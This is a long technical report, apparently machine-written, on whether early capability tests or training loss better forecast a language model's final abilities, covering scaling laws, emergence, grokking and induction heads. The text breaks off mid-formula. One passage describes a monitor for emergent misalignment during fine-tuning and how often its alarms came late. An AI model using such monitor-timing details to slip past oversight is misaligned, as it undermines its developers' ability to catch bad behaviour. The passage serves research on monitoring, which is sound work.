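# Do early tests of what a model can do predict its final capability better than training loss or reward?

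## The question, the signals and what counts as predicting better

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve one number. For a language model, this number is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward, a score for what the model does. Developers can read either number at any point in training, but they want to know whether the finished model will write working code, solve a physics problem or break into a computer network. They can try to infer this from the loss or reward, or they can test the partly trained model. Researchers have compared the two approaches in tiny laboratory models, families of matched models and large training runs, and the results do not all agree.

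Suppose two people follow the same training run. One watches only the loss curve, while the other ignores it and tests a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few thousand steps on arithmetic, programming and chemistry. The question is which of them can better predict, a third of the way through training, what the finished model will be able to do.

Developers track both training loss and test results during a run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by the developers SII and Xinxu AI, describes a model that a new team trained in three months on 11.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team recorded the loss layer by layer and ran dozens of evaluations on every intermediate checkpoint, producing more evidence than any team could read. A full-length run of this kind takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects can do only one, so a developer who misreads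 the signals halfway through will probably not get another try.

### Loss and the quantities derived from it

A language model reads text token by token and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training loss is the average penalty on the tokens that did come next. For a text of $T$ tokens, the next-token cross-entropy is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

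where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given all the tokens before it. Suppose that "The cat sat down" makes four tokens, and that a model gives them the probabilities 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The penalties are 2.30, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their mean, 1.15. A model that has learned nothing, and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

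Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is about 3.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the total penalty, converted from natural logarithms to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. The four tokens above have a total penalty of 6.64 bits and fill 16 bytes, so the figure is about 0.42.

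Loss is divided by bytes because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their losses per token cannot be compared. This reduces the bias from the tokenizer but does not remove it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which describes the lm-eval software library for testing language models, therefore slightly overstates the case when it reports bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) claims only that such rescaling reduces the bias, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows why some must remain. Bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the number of bits per token. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two changes do not cancel. Among untrained models, bits per byte on English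 web text is lowest at a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, these models all answer 22.95% of the questions correctly, yet their bits per byte on the correct answers range from 4.34 to 10.00. The remaining bias does not affect comparisons within a single run, where the tokenizer stays the same, but it does matter when comparing models with different tokenizers.

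Validation loss is the same error on text that the developers kept out of training. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the open model OLMo 3's validation set, which has 18,523 documents from web pages, books, code, Wikipedia and other sources. A model that reads the same text many times can memorise it, which lowers its training loss but not its validation loss. When the model reads each text only once, the two losses are nearly equal. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the smoothed training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text.

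Task loss has features of both training loss and early tests. It is the model's prediction error on the correct answers to a particular task. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) computes it by giving the model a test question, taking the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and dividing by the answer's length in bytes. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, but the calculation still requires a test. A study that finds "loss" to be a good predictor may have used this measure. Whether such a result counts as evidence for loss over tests is partly a matter of definition, but it does not show that training loss is a good predictor.

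Reward is used in reinforcement learning, where the model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training aims to increase the expected score, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, over problems $x$ and the model's answers $y$. Reward is therefore the counterpart of loss, except that training raises it instead of lowering it. Because reward is based on the model's answers to tasks, it already resembles a test result on the training problems, unlike loss on general text.

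### How loss became the default signal

People track training loss partly because it is convenient. The training procedure already calculates it at every step, and its curve is smooth, while test scores fluctuate. Heineman's group found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models.

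The larger reason is that loss turned out to follow simple laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many small and medium-sized models and found that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computing. For computing, allocated in the best way, their fit is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

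with $C_c$ a constant. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss much later on. With over 400 models, Hoffmann's group then fitted a formula in two variables,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

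where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ a floor that no model can get below, because text is not fully predictable. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan's fits had favoured growing the model much faster than the data.

One source of that disagreement is that losses measured mid-run can mislead. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of training, and the loss drops as they do. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a model whose schedule was set to end at that point. Kaplan's group used such mid-run losses in their fits, and Hoffmann's group argue that this made training on less data look worse than it is.

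Forecasting loss has helped produce a more capable model. Hoffmann's group used their fitted loss formulas to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it with as much compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU. However, the formulas do not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, and researchers still dispute whether abilities appear suddenly while the loss declines smoothly.

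### Behavioural signals

A behavioural signal is any measurement of what a model does when given a task. The kind that takes the least compute is the probe task, a small test of one ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) shows a model a random sequence twice and measures how much better it predicts the second copy. This tests whether the model can pick up a pattern and continue it.

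An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests, usually with an average as its main score. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses a suite of ten multiple-choice benchmarks on commonsense, science and general knowledge. In principle, an average is steadier than the score on a single probe, but it can hide how well a model does on the one ability somebody cares about.

Half-trained models often fail a test because they do not understand its format. To get around this, testers can put some solved examples in the prompt before the question (a few-shot test), or briefly fine-tune the checkpoint on example questions and answers before testing it. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, applies the second method, a "short-SFT probe" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), to successive checkpoints. From the end of general pretraining to the end of the next training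 stage, the score rose from 35.83% to 74.12% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 43.29% to 73.78% on HumanEval+, a programming test. The developers gave the last checkpoint three passes over the fine-tuning data and the earlier ones two, so some of the rise may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the checkpoint.

In this literature, "probe" can also mean an internal probe, which is a measurement of a model's activations or weights, such as whether some component of the network has begun to attend to the preceding token. An internal probe is not a behavioural signal because it requires no answer from the model. This report often discusses internal probes because they sometimes provide an earlier signal than either of the two being compared.

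### What counts as the finished model

Pretraining on general text produces a base model. Developers then post-train it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce the model people use. A casual test may miss some of that model's abilities. For example, the model may fail a problem with a bare prompt but solve it with a better prompt, a calculator or a little fine-tuning. Such efforts to bring out an ability are called elicitation. In this report, "final capability" means what the model can do after post-training and with a serious attempt at elicitation.

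Tests of a base model can fail to predict its final capability. *No Second Run* reports that base-model scores do not preserve the ranking that appears after post-training. Its developers therefore fine-tuned checkpoints briefly before judging them, and estimated each checkpoint's maximum ability by taking the best result over several test protocols. After fine-tuning, they found that the model had kept improving during some periods when its base scores seemed to stall. The paper also warns against chasing test scores by mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining too early, which raises current scores but can leave less room for improvement in post-training.

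Few studies try to predict final capability in this sense. Magnusson's group predict the test scores of fully trained base models with 1 billion parameters. Others stop after supervised fine-tuning. A signal that predicts results at these earlier stages may not predict final capability as well, though it seems fair to count its success as some evidence that it would.

### Three prediction problems

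People who ask whether a signal predicts capability may have any of three problems in mind. The first is predicting from an early checkpoint how capable the model will be at the end of the same run. The second is choosing which of several candidate runs to continue, when the runs are about the same size but use different data or training methods. The third is using small models to predict what a much larger one will do.

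A signal could predict the final result well within one training run but poorly between rival models of equal size. Within one run, almost everything improves together, so loss, test scores and even the number of steps all correlate with the final result. Rivals of equal size lack that common trend, and the small differences between them have varied causes. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) report that as models get bigger, lower perplexity goes with better results after fine-tuning. But among 50 variants of a single 1-billion-parameter model, the variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Part of this may come from the study's design, since some variants had trained on objectives other than next-token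 prediction, and ordinary perplexity puts those variants at a disadvantage.

In the same experiment, a few-shot test of answering questions from supplied documents identified the better variant in 70% to 77% of pairs. A few-shot test of answering from memory did so in 44% to 47%, and it was below chance even at predicting the results of fine-tuning on the same kind of question.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) covers all three problems, and loss predicts better on some than on others. Loss on web text did poorly at ranking 18 finished reasoning models from different families. In forecasts from the first 80,000 steps of one OLMo run to its end at 1.4 million steps, loss was the best of three methods on three of ten benchmarks. The forecast from loss missed the final accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on ARC Easy, a set of simpler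 science questions. It missed by 9.4 points on HellaSwag, which asks the model to choose the sensible continuation of a passage, while the paper's own measure missed by 0.3. That measure uses the model's predictions along expert-style solutions, so it is closely related to task loss.

### Yardsticks

"Predicts better" is also ambiguous. In an invented example, a developer records the validation loss and probe-task score of four rival models halfway through training, then uses each signal separately to forecast the models' final test scores.

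| Model | Loss at halfway | Probe score at halfway | Forecast from loss | Forecast from probe | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 12% | 64% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 2.05 | 9% | 66% | 40% | 60% |
| C | 2.20 | 4% | 52% | 24% | 50% |
| D | 2.30 | 6% | 38% | 26% | 40% |

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that a signal puts in the right order. Four models make six pairs. Ranking by loss gets one pair wrong, because B has a lower loss than A but ends up worse. Ranking by the probe task also gets one wrong, C and D. Both therefore have a decision accuracy of 5/6, or 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Magnusson's group use this measure for 25 training datasets, which make 300 pairs. They find that ranking models of about 150 million parameters gives the right order at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of the pairs.

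Rank correlation compares the two orderings as wholes. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$ and $n$ is the number of models. In the example both signals have two models out of place by one rank, so $\rho$ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The squares mean that one large misplacement costs more than several small ones. A signal that put the order as B, C, D, A would get half the pairs right, but its $\rho$ would be −0.2.

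The signals tie on both measures, but the choice between them matters a good deal to a developer who can finish only one model. A developer who relies on loss picks B, which scores ten points lower than A. One who uses the probe task picks A, and the task's confusion of C with D doesn't affect that choice.

Loss becomes the better predictor if we measure forecast error, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual score, either in points or as a fraction of the actual score. The forecasts from loss are off by 4 points on average and those from the probe task by 20. Someone who has to say in advance whether a model will pass some danger threshold needs a small error, while someone choosing between datasets only needs the forecasts to rank them correctly, even if every forecast is far too low.

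Small gaps may be noise under any of these measures. Magnusson's group trained their largest models three times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets, so a signal that misranks a pair one point apart may have missed only a difference due to chance.

### Warning time

For an ability that appears at some moment during training there is a further question: how long beforehand did the signal give its warning? Suppose that models A, B and C learn three-digit addition at steps 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000, and that D never learns it. An alarm based on loss goes off at steps 5,950, 6,950 and 7,950 and stays silent for D. An alarm based on a probe task goes off at 4,000, 5,500 and 6,000, and for D at 6,500. Both put A, B and C in the correct order, so each has a rank correlation of 1. The lead time of the loss alarm is 50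 steps, which is no use to anybody. The probe alarm has a median lead of 2,000 steps, but it has also raised a false alarm on the only run where there was nothing to warn about. (One such run is too few to estimate a rate from. Howe requires at least five.)

Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, and timed when each learned to continue a repeated pattern. The time at which training loss crossed a threshold, chosen in hindsight to favour loss, correlated with the time of learning at $\rho$ = 0.977. But the median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the loss signal came after the event. Howe calls the loss rule "a nowcast, not a forecast". An internal probe, which detects a component that attends to the previous token, had the same correlation with a median lead of 975 steps. Early tests of behaviour would have done no better than loss, since the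 gradual improvement in behaviour before the jump had practically no correlation with its timing (−0.03). The study is a single-author preprint on very small models. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the probe also gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not develop the ability.

Late alarms occur in larger models too. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The event is the first time the rate of such behaviour passes 6%, and the alarm is the first time the predicted rate does. In the 24 runs that had both, the alarm came early 4 times, late 4 times and at the crossing 16 times, for a median lead of zero. The monitor also produced five false positives,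 a rate of 2.0%, all in runs that later crossed the threshold. These count as mistakes when each checkpoint is scored separately, but they look more like early warnings when each run is scored as a whole.

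## Why loss and ability can come apart

Loss curves and test scores can show different trends partly because they are calculated differently. Training loss averages over every token, while most test scores count only fully correct answers. A large gain on a few tokens can therefore barely change the loss, and answers can get closer to correct without raising the score.

### A rare skill barely moves the average

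Suppose that 0.1% of the training tokens exercise one skill, such as balancing chemical equations. When the model learns the skill, its loss on those tokens falls by 1 nat (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so it gives the right tokens about 2.7 times the probability it gave them before. This large gain lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 0.001 nat.

Chance differences in loss between runs are often larger than that. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in random initialisation and data order had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats after training on just 200 million tokens. Larger runs vary less, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 for 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on three separately drawn pools of a billion tokens. In two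 of its four configurations, the chemistry skill's effect on loss would be smaller than one standard deviation. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) smooth validation loss before choosing a learning rate because they consider it noisy.

A developer watching a single run doesn't have to account for variation between seeds, but the loss is already falling as training continues. The fit by Kaplan's group implies that about 0.7% more compute lowers a loss of 3 by 0.001 nat. This is only a rough comparison, because the fit describes a series of models, each well sized for its compute, rather than one run. Still, it suggests that a new skill that lowered the loss by 0.001 nat would look like a little more training.

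Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of smooth loss curves on this arithmetic. They suppose that a model learns discrete skills, each either present or absent, starting with those that text calls for most often. The $k$-th skill comes up with a probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each skill lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the tokens where it applies, a model with the $n$ commonest skills has an expected loss of

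$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where the zeta function $\zeta$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a smooth power law, although every skill arrived in a jump. To try this out, they trained small networks on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks with $\alpha$ = 0.4, which means that the commonest subtask fills about 35% of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05%. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and at different times, while the total loss declined smoothly.

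The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud's group recorded the losses of Pythia models, an open family of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Tokens with a loss near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the mean, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Average loss therefore mainly reflects the text that a model still predicts badly, and much of that text may be unrelated to the skill in question.

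Splitting up the loss can recover some of the information lost in the average. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites Fang and colleagues (2024), who found that perplexity on the 9% of tokens they classed as key had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91% had almost none.

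Dilution matters less for common skills. If 5% of the tokens exercise a skill, the same gain of 1 nat lowers the average by 0.05, which is well above the noise in both studies. There is no dilution in a small laboratory model that trains on only one task. The average can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that gets better at predicting web page boilerplate may lower its loss by 0.05 without learning any chemistry.

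### All-or-nothing scoring hides early progress

Tests have a different weakness. If an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts, then the success rate is $p^{10}$.

| Probability of each token | Task loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
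| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.70, task loss nearly halves, but the test score stays below 3%. Between 0.80 and 0.95, the score climbs by about 49 points while task loss falls by only 0.17. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the model learned the task late and suddenly.

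Success rates multiply across skills as well as across tokens. If a problem requires three independent skills and a model applies each one correctly half the time, it solves the problem 12.5% of the time. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a demonstration that this multiplication makes abilities appear suddenly even when the skills they combine improve smoothly.

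Independence is a strong assumption, though, and long answers do not always produce a sharp jump. At $p$ = 0.80, the success rate could be anything from 0%, if every answer contains an error, to 80%, if the errors all fall in the same answers. If eight of the ten tokens are trivial and the model has an independent 0.80 chance of getting each of the two hard ones right, it succeeds 64% of the time.

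### The dispute over emergence

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many sudden abilities result from this kind of scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

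A test score that stays flat as models grow can mislead people about what larger models will do. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later model with a similar design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

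Wei's group knew about the scoring problem. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that task loss was already improving in small models whose scores were near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because they also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. The smoother loss also didn't let them predict the scale at which an ability would appear.

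Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. In their model, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, so the accuracy on an answer of $L$ tokens is roughly

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}$$

with $c$ a positive constant and $\alpha$ negative. The expression in square brackets rises smoothly, and raising it to the power $L$ produces the apparent jump. They acknowledge that the independence this requires is false, and use it as an approximation.

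They then tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions, and with these every model did better than chance even at perfect answers. In published BIG-Bench results, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. (That percentage would mean more if one knew what share of all the tasks used those two metrics.)

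A smoother metric is not necessarily a better measure of the ability. If the right sum is 4,237 and the model writes 9,237, it has only one wrong digit but is off by 5,000. Someone who needs correct sums still sees the success rate jump, however the number of wrong digits changes. They can use the argument to forecast the jump, by extrapolating the probability per token and converting it into a success rate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that the best metric depends on what people want, and they do not deny that some abilities may really emerge.

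Later work found jumps that remain under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored MMLU and a Chinese exam, C-Eval, by the probability of the correct option. That probability stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better, and Du's group point out that it can improve without any improvement on the task. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at picking the correct answer. This weakens one piece of the 2023 evidence, in which the emergent abilities of the LaMDA models disappeared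 under the Brier score.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) disagree with both camps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the results split into a failing cluster and a successful one. The share of successes changed gradually as the models grew, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump if one model failed and the next size up succeeded. The clusters remained when they scored each answer by its highest single-token loss instead of by exact match. They found something similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, after resetting some of its upper layers and continuing its training in 80 separate runs on data that was 10% MMLU examples. The models in the failing cluster did not produce a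 valid multiple-choice answer, so the split may have been more about format than knowledge.

If chance decides which cluster a run ends up in, a law fitted to other runs can only estimate the next run's odds of landing in each cluster. Testing that run early might show which one it will end up in, but Zhao's group compared finished models and did not check how early the clusters separate.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the sudden appearance of abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, but these measures do not test an ability. Scoring without partial credit probably explains many of the jumps on tasks with long answers, but it cannot explain a jump in the probability of the right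 answer, such as the one Du's group found.

### Wrong options matter in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so multiplying token probabilities does little harm there. Yet accuracy on them is hard to predict even from the loss on the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of the other options 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 0.5, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

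The loss on the right answer can improve even while accuracy gets worse. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and no wrong option more than 0.005, with the rest going to text outside the options. A later checkpoint has learned what sort of phrase belongs there, and gives 0.10 to the right answer and 0.15 to a plausible wrong one. The loss has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3, but the model now picks the wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options do tend to rise together as compute grows. They also found that, for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude.

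They measured how much predictability dropped at each step in calculating accuracy, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they counted only the probability on the listed options and rescaled it to add up to 1, which makes the score depend on the wrong options too. Converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. Some of this last decline is unavoidable because a single question can only be right or wrong, but that cannot account for the drop from 90% to 40%, where both measures are continuous. Switching to the Brier score did not make the scores more predictable, although it had smoothed LaMDA's curves in 2023.

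Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because changes in probability among the wrong options affect accuracy only where one of them competes with the right answer. Forecasting accuracy from probabilities would require predicting the strongest wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible and leave it to future work.

### Small tests give uncertain scores

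A test is also a sample of questions. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each of 200 questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 points, so its score will usually land somewhere between 6% and 14%. A real improvement from 10% to 12% adds four right answers on average, which luck could easily add or take away. Giving both checkpoints the same questions removes part of this uncertainty.

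Sampling error makes the problem of all-or-nothing scoring worse. In the ten-token example, a model with $p$ = 0.50 has an 82% chance of getting none of the 200 questions right. At $p$ = 0.60 its success rate is six times as high, but it still has a 30% chance of scoring zero. The zero scores of small models may therefore reflect the size of the test more than the models' ability, which fits what Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found when they added questions.

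Adding questions to a test does not remove the variation that comes from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and the variation between fine-tuning runs with different seeds at roughly twice that. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging the results of several checkpoints reduces the noise within a run.

### What task loss can and cannot tell

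Task loss avoids much of this. It is measured only on the task, so other text does not dilute it, and it reflects partial progress on every question. For a single question, it is also exactly related to the chance of success. Du and colleagues write the probability of producing the answer $y$ to the question $x$ as $\exp(-\ell(y \mid x))$, where $\ell$ is the total loss on the answer's tokens. This does not assume that the tokens are independent, because the model predicts each token given the ones before it.

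Averaging over questions weakens the link between loss and success rate. A model with a loss of 2.3 on each of two questions has a 10% chance of answering each correctly, for an average success rate of 10%. Another model with losses of 0.1 and 4.5 has the same average loss, but its chances are 90% and 1%, for an average success rate of about 46%. Task loss also does not account for the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. It requires a reference answer too, but a model may solve a mathematics problem by steps that no reference contains.

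General loss can fail to reflect a skill, and a pass/fail test can fail to show progress towards it. Task loss lies somewhere between the two. How often each failure occurs depends on how common the skill is in the training text and how the test scores it, so experiments are needed to determine which signal predicts better.

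## Small training runs in which an ability appears suddenly

The cleanest experiments use very small networks. Unlike a large model, a network that fits on a single graphics card can be retrained dozens of times with different random seeds. Researchers can define the exact moment when the network acquires an ability and measure how far in advance each signal predicted it. They can also set up runs in which the ability cannot develop and count how often a signal predicts it anyway.

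### Grokking and hidden progress

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on half of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97 and tested them on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half improved very little for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect too. The researchers called this late jump grokking.

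Neither the loss nor the test showed that the jump was coming. Training loss had fallen long before, and validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. A test at step 50,000 would have shown the network doing little better than guessing. The jump does not always happen. On $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, one of the more complicated operations, the networks memorised their examples but never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

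*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network makes progress during such a plateau or eventually stumbles on the answer. It used parity problems, in which the input is a string of, say, 50 bits and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The network has to find out which three. A network that has found only two of them does no better than guessing, because the third flips the answer half the time. Loss and error therefore stay flat for most of training and then drop suddenly, even when the network gets fresh examples at every step and has nothing to memorise.

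During the plateau, training made progress that neither the loss nor the error rate reflected. The weights moved gradually further from their starting values throughout. A random search would have finished early in a few runs, but in a million trials, none finished much sooner than the median. The time a run took depended mainly on its initial weights and much less on which examples it received.

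In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network learns while it groks. Their network adds numbers modulo 113. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles and reads off the result, using five frequencies. Knowing this method, they could split the network's output at any checkpoint. The "restricted loss" keeps only the parts of the output at those five frequencies, so it measures how well the circle method works by itself. The "excluded loss" removes those parts and measures how well the network does on the training examples by memorisation.

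The network memorised its examples until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only after that, when the network had already learned the circle method and was losing its memorised answers.

This warning came only in hindsight, though. Nanda's group knew which frequencies to look at because they had reverse-engineered the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the two measures to a wider class of mathematical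 operations, partly to address the worry that they might work for only one task. Developers of language models rarely know the rule behind the correct answers beforehand, but researchers who do know it don't need the finished network. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the answers to one task follow a checkerboard pattern on a 48-by-48 grid, so researchers can isolate the part of the output that fits this pattern at any checkpoint.

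Grokking also depends on the training conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where researchers had first seen it. A training run therefore won't necessarily have a plateau of a million steps.

### How a model learns to continue a pattern

In language models, the best-studied sudden change involves attention heads. An attention head is a component that lets the model, at each token, take in information from selected earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that continues repeated patterns. Suppose that a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and that the model has now reached another "Mrs". Treating "Dursley" as one token, the pair works like this:

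1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the *induction head* searches for a position that "Mrs" preceded, and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

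The induction head can't do its job until the previous-token head exists. A head chooses positions by the information they hold, and before the first step the position of "Dursley" holds nothing about "Mrs". A model with a single layer cannot carry out the steps one after the other, and it never forms induction heads. Olsson's group tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that every head could mix in information from the preceding token directly. One-layer models then learned to use their context much as deeper models do, and the deeper models learned it earlier. (Real circuits are messier, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that several heads of each kind can cooperate.)

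In ordinary models with more than one layer, the change came abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Olsson's group measured the benefit of more context by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 while the induction heads formed. The models got better at predicting the later occurrences of "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

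The change also produced a visible bump in the training loss. Olsson's group point out that this is unusual, and that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely show on the loss curve. Training loss is more likely to track the ability to continue a pattern than almost any other ability, because continuing patterns helps predict so much text.

### Forecasting when the ability arrives

Much of the timing follows from the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

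$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

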